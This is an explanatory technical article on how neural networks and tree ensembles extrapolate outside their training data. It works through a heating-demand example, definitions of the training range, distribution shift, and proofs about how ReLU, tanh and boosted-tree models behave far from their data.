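# How neural networks extrapolate outside their training range

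## Training range, extrapolation and regime shift

A predictive model in machine learning is trained on examples that each pair some inputs, such as the temperature on a past day, with an output, such as the energy a town used that day. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. The region of input values the examples cover is the training range, and a prediction for an input outside it is an extrapolation. A model trained only on winter days still returns a number for a heatwave, and that number depends at least as much on the type of model as on the data.

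Poor extrapolation already causes problems in practice. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that learned weather models perform worse than physical ones on record-breaking events, and that similar difficulties arise in predicting peak river flows and protein fitness.

### A heating model on a warm day

In an invented example, the energy a town's buildings use for heating, hot water and cooling falls from 100 units at 0 °C to 40 at 15 °C, following the line 100 − 4T, where T is the temperature in °C. Demand then stays at 40 up to 22 °C, where air conditioners start to switch on, and rises by 5 units per degree after that. An analyst trains two models on days between 0 and 15 °C. Above 15 °C, one model continues the straight line and the other repeats the last value it learned, about 42.

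| Temperature | True demand | Line continued | Last value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| 20 °C | 40 | 20 | 42 |
| 25 °C | 55 | 0 | 42 |
| 30 °C | 80 | −20 | 42 |

Neither model is wrong by more than 2 units on the training days, but at 30 °C the line misses by 100 units and the flat model by 38. The flat model has the smaller error here only because of how the example is built. If demand had kept falling until it reached zero at 25 °C, the line would have been correct up to that temperature.

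### The models behind the two answers

ReLU networks typically extrapolate in a straight line. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs max(0, z), so it is either off or passes z on unchanged. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is an affine function of its input, so its graph bends only where a unit switches.

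Such a network can represent the true curve with just three units. The function 100 − 4·max(0, T) + 4·max(0, T − 15) + 5·max(0, T − 22) gives the right demand at every temperature from 0 °C up. But the records contain no days above 15 °C, so nothing in training makes the network place bends at 15 and 22 °C. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the general mechanism: no new boundaries form beyond the edge of the data because there is no data there to create them, so the outermost piece extends indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained ReLU networks become almost linear a short distance outside the training data.

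The repeated value is typical of decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one variable with a threshold, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. *Decision Trees*, from the user guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that the standard method tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring training values, and that a leaf normally predicts the mean output of the training examples in it. Suppose the analyst has one day at each whole degree from 0 to 15 °C and allows three questions in a row. The tree then has eight leaves of two days each. The last leaf holds the days at 14 and 15 °C, with demands of 44 and 40, so it predicts 42 for everything above 13.5 °C.

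People rarely use one tree alone. A random forest grows many trees independently, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001) set out in *Greedy function approximation*, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* calls gradient boosting an excellent model for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Tree ensembles, the common name for both methods, are mostly used on this kind of data. Their output also saturates, meaning it stops changing as the input moves further beyond the data. This happens because every such input lands in an outermost cell, where the model returns the value it learned at the edge (*Modeling Shipping Emissions*, 2026).

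### Three boundaries around the data

If a network has one input and its training values stop at 15, it seems clear that 30 is outside the data. But when there are several inputs, researchers draw the boundary in different places or don't draw it at all. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports finding no definition of extrapolation in the machine-learning literature, although *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) had given one a few months earlier.

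Dubois and colleagues count an input as an extrapolation if at least one of its variables is outside that variable's range in the training data, which makes the training range a box. This is easy to compute but misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose the heating model also takes hours of daylight, and that in the records every cold day is short and every mild day is long. An unusually warm December day of 14 °C with eight hours of light is inside both ranges, but the data contains nothing like it.

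A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. On a flat chart, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. The December day is outside it because the recorded days form a narrow diagonal band. The REx paper uses the hull to define extrapolation, and so did King and Zeng in 2006, according to *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022). The 2022 paper adds that a hull can contain large areas with no data. If the analyst had lost every record between 6 and 9 °C, a day at 7.5 °C would still be inside the hull.

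Xu and colleagues instead define the training range as the support of the training distribution. A point is in the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has a positive probability of containing a training input. If the process that generates the records never produces a day between 6 and 9 °C, that gap is outside the range. A weakness of this definition is that the support belongs to an idealised distribution that nobody observes. If temperatures followed a bell curve, the support would be the entire number line and no temperature would count as an extrapolation. For practical purposes, Engelke and colleagues therefore prefer to define extrapolation relative to the sample, because estimates are poor wherever data are few or absent, even inside the support.

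Whether a point counts as extrapolation can depend on the definition used. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* that the hull and support definitions are not completely compatible. None of the definitions directly measures how hard a point is to predict. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparse part of the interior. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 inputs, new points almost never fall inside the hull. For the heating model with temperature as its only input and no gaps in the records, the box and the hull are both 0 to 15 °C.

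### When the inputs change and when the rule changes

A model can also fail on inputs that appeared many times in its training data. Suppose the town insulates its houses, and demand on heating days drops by 30 per cent. At 5 °C, demand falls from 80 units to 56, but both models still predict about 80. Checking the temperature would not reveal the error, because 5 °C is well inside the training range.

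In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule linking input to output stays the same. That rule is written p(y|x), the distribution of the output given the input. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses this definition and calls the opposite case, where p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not, concept shift. The insulated houses are an example of concept shift. Covariate shift need not involve extrapolation. A winter with twice as many days near 0 °C is a covariate shift, but it does not harm a model that is accurate at those temperatures. The terms are not used consistently, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one published definition of covariate shift under which p(y|x) does change.

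A regime shift occurs when a different process or rule comes to govern the output, whether or not the inputs look new. The term is broader than concept shift because it also covers cases where the inputs and the rule change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered these cases rarer and impossible to solve.

The 30 °C day shows why the broader term is useful. Someone who knows the whole demand curve would say that only the temperature has changed, while someone who has only the winter records would see air conditioning as a new process. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the data cannot determine which description is right. Training data determine p(y|x) only where training inputs occur. Elsewhere, p(y|x) can take any value without contradicting the data, so the usual measure of how far it has shifted becomes arbitrary.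 The paper proposes a replacement that pairs new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compares the outputs across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it measures a slightly different quantity. Even if demand really did continue down the line to −20, the measure would register a shift, because demand on the warm day would differ from demand on the days paired with it.

Whether a change counts as a change in the inputs or in the rule also depends on which variables the analyst recorded. In his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the philosopher David Corfield observes that a shift may come from an omitted feature, and that including it would have left only a covariate shift. If insulation thickness were an input, the refurbished houses would look unlike the training data, and a check on inputs could catch them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation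 to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of rule changes in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that influence both inputs and output).

### Why the data do not pick a continuation

Dubois and colleagues note that infinitely many functions agree with a given one throughout the training range and differ from it outside. Corfield connects this problem to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. In the riddle, a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen before that date supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. People choose green because of what else they know about minerals and light.

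Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a limit on how reliably training data can distinguish two candidate processes. Suppose the candidates differ by at most ε (as a root-mean-square average) over the training range, and there are n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any test on those observations, the probability of identifying the candidate correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) for at least one of the two, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 winter days, noise of 10 units and candidates half a unit apart, this ceiling is about 60 per cent. With 10,000 days it is above 99 per cent, so more data can separate candidates that differ a little inside the range. The straight line and the true heating curve don't differ at all there, so ε is zero and the ceiling is 50 per cent however many winter days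 are observed.

Small differences between two functions inside the training range can become enormous outside it. In one test pair, x² and 4^(x−1), the functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 their values are 100 and 262,144.

When several functions fit the training data equally well, assumptions have to determine which one to use outside the training range. *Engression* (2023) measures the remaining uncertainty as the largest possible disagreement between two functions in a class that match perfectly within the support. This disagreement is zero for straight lines, since two lines that agree from 0 to 15 °C agree everywhere, but it has no limit for continuous functions in general. Extrapolation therefore depends on the choice of function class, and good accuracy on winter days is no evidence that the choice is right.

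### What "plausible" can mean

In its weakest sense, the word means that a value could occur. −20 fails this test because buildings cannot use negative energy, but 42 passes even though it is wrong by 38.

A stronger assumption limits the shape of the curve. Pfister and Bühlmann, as described by Engelke and colleagues, assume that the function's derivatives outside the data stay within the bounds seen inside it, and derive upper and lower limits on the outcome. A simplified version for the heating model would allow slopes of up to 4 units per degree in either direction, which puts demand at 30 °C between −20 and 100. The true value, 80, is inside that interval partly by luck, because air conditioning raises demand by 5 units per degree, which breaks the assumption.

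Knowledge from outside the training data can also make an extrapolation plausible. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) starts from reference functions, each guaranteed to be within a stated tolerance of the true function outside the training range. The method then moves any prediction that violates these limits back within them. For the heating model, a reference might be the summer demand curve of a similar town. The guarantee is only as good as the tolerance, which has to come from a source other than the winter records.

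### Masking an error and fixing it

Suppose the analyst adds a safeguard that raises any prediction below 40, the lowest demand in the records, to 40. On a 20 °C day, this changes the line's prediction from 20 to 40, which is correct. On a 30 °C day, it changes the prediction from −20 to 40, but the true demand is 80.

A safeguard fixes an extrapolation if it makes the error small, as at 20 °C, and masks it if the output looks ordinary but the error is still large, as at 30 °C. How small the error must be depends on the use. A utility with 10 units of spare capacity can absorb an error of 5 but not one of 40. A safeguard that masks an error can still reduce it. At 30 °C the error fell from 100 to 40, which would improve any average score. But the operator loses the warning, because a forecast of −20 prompts a phone call, whereas a forecast of 40 looks like any mild day.

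Replacing the model's answer with a fallback, such as last summer's average or a human estimate, likewise fixes the error only if the fallback is close to the truth. In the newly insulated houses, the safeguard never triggers because at 5 °C the model predicts about 80, well above the limit, but the houses actually use 56.

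## What is proved about ReLU networks far from their data

A network trained only on winter records will still make a prediction at 30 °C, although those records alone cannot determine what it should predict. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the predictions ReLU networks make in such cases. Some of the proofs use only the structure of the network and hold for any weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Others also use the way training sets those weights, and these prove more but need much stronger assumptions.

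### Every ray ends on one straight piece

A ReLU network with one input and two hidden units can compute f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 4·max(0, x − 2). Below x = 0, both units are off and the output is zero. Between 0 and 2, only the first unit is on and the slope is 2. Beyond 2, both units are on, and the slope stays at 2 + 4 = 6 however large x gets because there is no third unit to switch.

This network approximates x² fairly well between 0 and 4. It matches exactly at 0, 2 and 4, and is never more than 1 away in between. At x = 10 it returns 20 + 32 = 52, while x² is 100. At x = 100 it returns 592, while x² is 10,000.

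Larger networks behave in the same way. As long as no unit switches, the network is one affine function, Vx + a. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a region with flat boundaries. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ray from the origin eventually enters one of these regions and stays there. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many patterns, the ray can change regions only finitely many times. The same reasoning applies to a ray that starts anywhere else, such as at the edge of the training range.

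The argument also applies to convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. It applies only to piecewise affine operations, so it excludes, for example, layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread for each input.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) state in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, along any direction, the output of a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width approaches a straight line that depends only on that direction. So no ReLU network, however large, can follow a sine wave or a parabola indefinitely.

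The result does not rule out a correct heating forecast, because the town's demand curve is itself made of straight pieces. Counting pieces proves that a network eventually becomes linear, but it does not show where the last bend lies. If we subtract 6·max(0, x − 1,000) from the two-unit network, the output is unchanged up to x = 1,000 and stays at 5,992 beyond it. Both versions fit the data between 0 and 4 equally well, and both have finitely many pieces.

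### Why a distant input can look certain

Straight-line growth also affects a classifier's confidence. A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The confidence in class k is e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the higher score minus the lower one.

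Suppose the gap equals the distance t from the origin. The confidence is then 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10, although the class of the second input is no clearer. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. The constant is 10 in the last column of the table.

| Distance t | Confidence | Confidence with scores divided by 10 |
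|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

The correction only moves the problem ten times further out.

Hein and colleagues proved a general version of this. Within each region, the scores are Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes for each class. The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Then, for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α such that, on the input αx, the network assigns some class a confidence of at least 1 − ε. The confidence tends to 1 as α grows.

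In the proof, one class has the largest slope along the ray in the last region the ray enters, so its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. If two classes shared the row with the largest slope, the gap between their scores would stay constant, and if those scores were equal, the confidence in each class would remain at 0.5. The condition on V excludes this case, and "almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two different rows tie. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

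The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far they had to scale up images of random noise before ordinary trained networks were 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small colour photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the team moved these values back into the range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95 per cent confidence to between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the images. Training methods that penalise confidence on noise reduced this share but did not prevent high confidence on inputs of unlimited size.

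Not all classifiers are highly confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, and each bump shrinks as e^(−γr²) with the distance r from its centre. Far from all the data, every score is close to zero, so every class gets about the same confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that with K classes, each confidence is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches (1/γ)·log(A/log(1 + Kε)), where A is the largest total absolute difference between the coefficients of any two classes. For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance (not squared) is about 2.5. This is an example of reversion to a constant, in which a model gives nearly the same default answer for all very unfamiliar inputs.

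Unlike a forecast of −20 units, a confidence of 0.99995 gives an operator no reason to suspect an error.

### What training adds

The results so far hold for any weights, including random ones, but how soon a network becomes linear depends on which weights training produces. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) lets us work this out for an idealised network that is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and is trained by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

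The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at one input affects the prediction at the other. It is the sum, over all weights, of the output's rate of change with respect to each weight at x times the same rate at x′. In a model with a single weight, f(x) = θx, the rate of change is x, so the kernel is K(x, x′) = x·x′. Any step that raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.1 raises the prediction at x = 10 by 1. Fitting the data therefore also changes the predictions outside the training range, by amounts that the kernel determines.

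Let u be the list of predictions on the training inputs and y the list of correct outputs. During training, u changes at the rate −H(u − y), where H is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. In an ordinary network H changes as the weights move. In the infinitely wide one it stays constant, and training ends at a function with an explicit formula:

f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ)) · H⁻¹ · y

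If the one-weight model has a single training example, with input 1 and output 3, the formula gives f(x) = (x/1)·3 = 3x for every x, inside and outside the data.

Infinitely many functions fit the winter records, and this formula selects one of them. Xu and colleagues use an equivalent description, in which training finds the function with the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all those that the kernel's building blocks can form and that fit the data exactly. For a two-layer ReLU network (one layer of hidden units and an output layer), the building blocks come from infinitely many random directions, and each is zero on one side of a flat boundary and linear on the other.

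### How quickly the line sets in

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns a two-layer ReLU network that minimises squared error in the NTK setting. Between distances t and t + h from the origin in direction v, the network's average slope is [f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h. As t grows, this slope tends to a constant β_v, which depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so going ten times as far out reduces the bound on it to a tenth.

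The rate comes from each unit's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted inputs. Near the origin the bias can determine whether a unit is on, but far away the weighted inputs outweigh it and only the direction of the input matters. The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, so the angle between a point at distance t and its eventual direction is arctan(1/t). If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, the share of units not yet in their final state is this angle divided by 180°, which is 25 per cent at t = 1, 3.2 per cent at t = 10 and 0.32 per cent at t = 100.

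Counting linear pieces could not have proved this result, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many bends and so need not have a last one. The theorem shows that the output straightens anyway. The theorem also applies to the function that training finds, whereas the piece-counting argument applies to every function the network could represent. *Exactness at Inference* draws the same distinction and notes that the two results agree, though they are different claims.

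The theorem does not specify how far outside the training range a network becomes almost linear, because the constant hidden in O(1/t) depends on the training data and t is measured from the origin rather than from the edge of the training range. Xu and colleagues found by experiment that networks become almost linear just outside their data.

A function can be linear along every ray without being linear overall. The function |x₁| + |x₂| equals t at the point (t, 0) and 2t at (t, t), so it rises at a constant but different rate along each ray. Theorem 1 does not rule out a network matching this function far from the data, but it does rule out matching x₁², which keeps getting steeper.

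### When the line is the right one

If the true function is linear, a straight continuation has the right shape, but the network still has to learn the right slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues show in Lemma 1 when this is guaranteed in the NTK setting, for a target β·x with d inputs and no constant term. If the training set contains d perpendicular points and their opposites, a two-layer ReLU network equals the target everywhere. With two inputs, the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough.

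The opposite points matter because a ReLU unit is active only for inputs on one side of its boundary. Every unit has one point of each opposite pair on its active side, which gives it d independent examples to learn from. In the solution, each unit contributes a slope of 2β when active. Half of the units are active at any input, so the average slope is β.

In practice, nobody chooses training data this carefully, so Theorem 2 replaces the special points with a condition on where data can occur. The possible training inputs must include a connected set that contains a point in every direction from the origin, as a square around the origin does. The learned function then converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows. Even a tiny disc around the origin satisfies the condition, since the distance of the points doesn't matter. Such a small disc is enough because the theorem assumes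 noise-free outputs and an unlimited supply of examples.

The heating model shows that such a guarantee can hold while the forecast is badly wrong. With one input there are only two directions, above zero and below it, and temperatures from 0 to 15 °C cover only one. Suppose the analyst subtracts the averages, 7.5 °C and 70 units, a common step before training. The inputs now run from −7.5 to 7.5, and the adjusted demand is exactly −4 times the adjusted temperature. This data meets the condition, so the network converges to that line at every temperature. At 30 °C the line gives 70 − 4 × 22.5 = −20, while the true demand is 80. The theorem guarantees that the network learns the winter line, but the forecast is correct only where the town's demand follows that line.

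With several inputs, the condition can fail because some combinations never occur. Suppose hours of daylight rose exactly in step with temperature throughout the records. After the same subtraction, the days would all lie on one diagonal line, which covers only two of the infinitely many directions. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about a warm day with little light. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why spurious correlations harm extrapolation, and give the example of a set of images in which camels appear only in deserts.

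Ordinary linear regression has a similar but weaker requirement. It needs d independent points to determine d slopes, but not the opposite points, because the same slopes apply on both sides of the origin. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, so it needs data from both sides.

### Depth, loss and the origin

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only two-layer networks, and most networks in use are deeper. Wu and colleagues extended the linear result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, again in the NTK setting. Their kernel leaves out the constants that units normally add, as does the proof of Lemma 1. Without these constants, no unit switches along a ray from the origin, so the output is exactly linear along the whole ray. Their result therefore doesn't establish how quickly an ordinary deep network, whose units do have constants, becomes linear outside its training data.

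The squared-error assumption excludes most classifiers, because people usually train them with a different error measure, cross-entropy. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to those classifiers because it holds for any weights.

A more surprising restriction is that the NTK of a ReLU network treats the origin differently from every other location, even though the origin may be arbitrary, like zero on the Celsius scale. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) reverses the usual arrangement by moving all the training data very far from the origin in one direction and predicting near the origin. In that limit the output is quadratic. An analyst who recorded temperatures in kelvin would have winter data between 273 and 288, so predictions towards zero would be closer to Kim's case than to Theorem 1.

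Kim's result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns points far from the origin. No finite ReLU network can be exactly quadratic. A very wide one could approximate a parabola with many short straight pieces, but along any ray it would still have a last piece, which continues in a straight line forever. A statement about an infinitely wide network can therefore fail to be exactly true of any network that someone could build.

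### Networks that level off or curve

How a network continues outside its training range depends on its activation function, the rule a unit applies to its weighted inputs. The older functions tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped curves that level off on both sides, tanh at −1 and 1 and sigmoid at 0 and 1. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network with any number of inputs approaches a constant as the input moves farther out in each direction, but they gave no rate.

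Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, bounded how fast the output of a tanh or sigmoid network approaches its limit outside the training range, for networks of any depth with one input and one output. If the training range ends at b, the output at any x above b is within C·e^(−κ(x − b)) of its limit, for some positive constants C and κ. A similar bound holds below the range, usually with a different limit.

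The proof works through the layers in order. In the first layer, each unit receives a value that grows in proportion to x, unless its weight is zero. Tanh(z) approaches its limit of 1 or −1 exponentially, with an error of at most 2e^(−2|z|). The second layer therefore receives almost constant values, and its outputs also settle at an exponential rate. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output.

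Exponential convergence can still be slow, because κ depends on the weights. For example, 10·tanh(x) returns 7.6 at x = 1 and 9.95 at x = 3, while 10·tanh(x/100) has the same limit but returns only 0.5 at x = 5 and does not reach 9.95 until x = 300. The main text describes convergence to a constant as the network approaches the border of its training domain. The formal version in the appendix is weaker. It bounds how far the output is from its limit beyond the border, and this bound may be too loose at the border itself to rule anything out.

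These networks saturate, but not necessarily at the same value in every direction. For example, 10·tanh(x) approaches 10 as x goes to infinity and −10 as x goes to negative infinity, so two inputs far from the training data can receive opposite outputs.

Many newer networks use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as Swish and GELU. Ziyin and colleagues argue that their proof extends to activations that approach ReLU far from zero, including Swish. *Exactness at Inference* warns against reasoning from the shape of a single unit. A GELU unit flattens on one side and grows on the other, but the paper measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides. This happens because a network can contain units that face in opposite directions, so some grow on each side.

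A network that multiplies the outputs of its layers can follow a curve outside its training range. The product max(0, x)·max(0, x) equals x² for positive x, so it gives 100 at x = 10, where the two-unit network gave 52. Wu and colleagues studied polynomial networks, which multiply layers element by element. They proved that in the NTK setting, a network of degree N extrapolates along a ray as a polynomial of degree at most N.

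They also state, as a counterpart to Lemma 1, that a polynomial network of degree two learns any quadratic target xᵀβx exactly if the training data contain d perpendicular unit vectors and their negatives. As stated, this cannot hold for every quadratic. The target 2x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a network trained on only those points in the NTK setting learns the zero function, but the target equals 2 at (1, 1). To learn this target, the training data would at least have to include points where both inputs are nonzero.

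The result about degree does not depend on this. A higher degree allows more continuations outside the training range, but it also introduces a new source of error. If the true function is a straight line and noise leaves a spurious term of 0.01x² in the fitted polynomial, that term adds an error of 1 at x = 10 and 100 at x = 100.

### From an infinite network to a finite one

The NTK theorems describe the limit of infinite width, so their relevance to a real network depends on how wide it must be before the limit describes it well. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) calculated explicit widths for one part of the theory. Zhu proved that the training error of a sufficiently wide two-layer tanh network falls exponentially, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The proof requires a width of roughly 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion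 units for 16 training examples, and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32.

These widths are sufficient, but much narrower networks may well behave the same way. The theorem also concerns errors on the training data, not extrapolation, and its assumptions exclude ReLU. Still, its rigorous guarantee applies only at widths far greater than those of any network in use.

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested experimentally whether wide networks of practical design behave as the NTK predicts, and found across several domains that they do not. They examined properties such as faster optimisation and reliable uncertainty estimates, so their result does not refute straight-line extrapolation. But it means the NTK alone is weak evidence about when a particular trained network becomes linear.

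For a finite ReLU network, the weights are enough to find where the final linear piece begins, without the NTK. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, a unit that computes max(0, wx + b) switches at x = −b/w, so the largest of these values is the last point where the network's output can bend. If the last bend in the heating model is at 14.2 °C, all forecasts for warmer days lie on one line, and two evaluations in that range determine the line. With more layers or inputs, the on/off pattern of the units at a chosen point determines the boundaries of the linear region around it, and one can calculate where a ray leaves that region. Repeating this step leads to the last region on the ray.

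The analyst can therefore know before summer that the network will predict −20 for a 30 °C day, but not how much energy the town will use.

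## Why tree ensembles flatten out beyond their data

The last threshold in a tree ensemble always lies within the training range, because the standard algorithm never places one beyond the data. This makes it easier to locate than the last bend in a ReLU network, which can be far outside the training range and has to be calculated.

### No threshold beyond the last data point

Suppose a tree learns y = 2x from the ten points x = 1, 2, …, 10. Its thresholds lie halfway between neighboring points, so none can be higher than 9.5, and every larger x lands in the same leaf as x = 10. If that leaf holds x = 9 and x = 10, it returns the mean of their outputs, 18 and 20. The tree therefore predicts 19 at x = 20, where the true value is 40, and still predicts 19 at x = 1,000, where the true value is 2,000.

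Growing the tree further barely helps. With another threshold at 9.5, the last leaf holds only x = 10 and returns 20, so the error at x = 20 falls from 21 to 20.

With several inputs, once one input passes its highest training value, raising it further does not change the result of any split. The prediction outside the training range is therefore the same as at the nearest point of the box around the data. If the heating model also takes hours of daylight, a tree makes the same forecast for a 30 °C day with ten hours of light as for a 15 °C day with ten hours. Its forecast for a 30 °C day with eleven hours may differ, because the daylight thresholds still apply.

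Combining such trees doesn't prevent this flattening. *On the reduction of negative-weight events in MC@NLO with Machine Learning techniques* (2026) explains that their sum is constant across any region where the input stays in the same leaf of every tree. These regions are generally smaller than the leaves of any single tree, so an ensemble can follow a curve in finer steps inside the data. Outside the data, none of the trees has any thresholds left to cross, so the sum stays constant.

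### A forest stays within its training outputs

A random forest also has a limit that applies to every input, familiar or not. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write its prediction as a weighted average of the training outputs Y₁ to Yₙ:

Ŷ(x) = w₁(x)·Y₁ + … + wₙ(x)·Yₙ

In a single tree, a leaf with k training examples gives each of them a weight of 1/k and all the others a weight of zero. (An example that appears twice in the tree's random resample counts twice.) These weights are never negative and add up to 1. The forest averages the weights across its trees, so the same is true of the forest's weights. Its prediction is therefore a weighted average of the training outputs, which cannot be above the largest output or below the smallest.

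A forest trained on the ten points from y = 2x cannot return more than 20. It usually returns less, because about 35 per cent of random resamples of those points leave out x = 10. If every tree splits until each leaf holds a single x value, a large forest returns about 19.0 at x = 20.

The limit can be useful. A forest trained on the winter records can never forecast negative demand, and the same limit applies to forests that researchers have placed inside climate models.

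### Boosting can exceed its training outputs

Gradient boosting adds up its error-correcting trees instead of averaging them. In the usual formula, given in *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026), the model starts from the mean training output and adds a scaled version of each new tree. Several trees can each contribute to the sum at a point where no training example corrects it.

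Suppose an ensemble is trained on three points with two inputs each: (0, 0) with output 0, (1, 0) with output 1, and (0, 1) with output 1. Each tree splits once, at 0.5 on one of the inputs, and the model adds each tree's output without scaling it down. The table shows the predictions as the number of trees grows.

| Trees | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
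| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At (1, 1), the boosted model approaches 2, twice the largest training output, while a forest cannot exceed 1. The point is inside the box around the data but outside the convex hull, so it combines values that appear in the training data in a new way. The three training points fit both y = x₁ + x₂, under which boosting is right and the forest is wrong, and y = max(x₁, x₂), under which the true value is 1 and boosting is wrong.

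The result also depends on tree depth. A tree with two splits in a row can fit all three points exactly, which leaves no errors for later trees to correct, and the prediction at (1, 1) is then 1.

Boosting still saturates. At (100, 100) the one-question model returns 2, as it does at (1, 1), although x₁ + x₂ is 200.

### Corn yields and exoplanet radii

Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem when forecasting corn yields in Iowa counties. They trained a forest on earlier years, starting in 1988, and gave it the weather and soil data for the forecast year. For 2015, the forest's root-mean-square error was slightly more than 10 per cent higher than that of an ordinary linear regression.

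There are two proposed explanations for the error. Some years were so hot and dry that temperature and rainfall went beyond the range of the training years. Yields had also risen over time as seeds and farming technology improved, and a forest cannot forecast a yield higher than any in its training data. The 10 per cent figure doesn't separate these causes. Better seeds raise the yield that the same weather produces, so part of the error may come from this change in how yield depends on weather, and would occur even in a year of ordinary weather.

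The same team isolated the effect of new inputs in a simulation whose output included a term 10Z, with Z ranging from 0 to 0.8 in training and from 0 to 1 in testing. The forest's errors became relatively large once Z passed 0.8. The term grows by 2 units between Z = 0.8 and Z = 1, and a forest whose predictions have flattened out misses that whole increase.

Ulmer-Moll, Santos and colleagues (2019) observed this flattening in *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation*. They trained a forest to predict a planet's radius from seven properties of the planet and its star, then varied one input for each of two newly discovered planets while holding the others constant. For TOI-163 b, the predicted radius was the same at every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, although the training sample went down to 2,560 K. For GJ 357 b, it was the same at every stellar mass above 1.6 solar masses, although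 the sample went up to 2.8.

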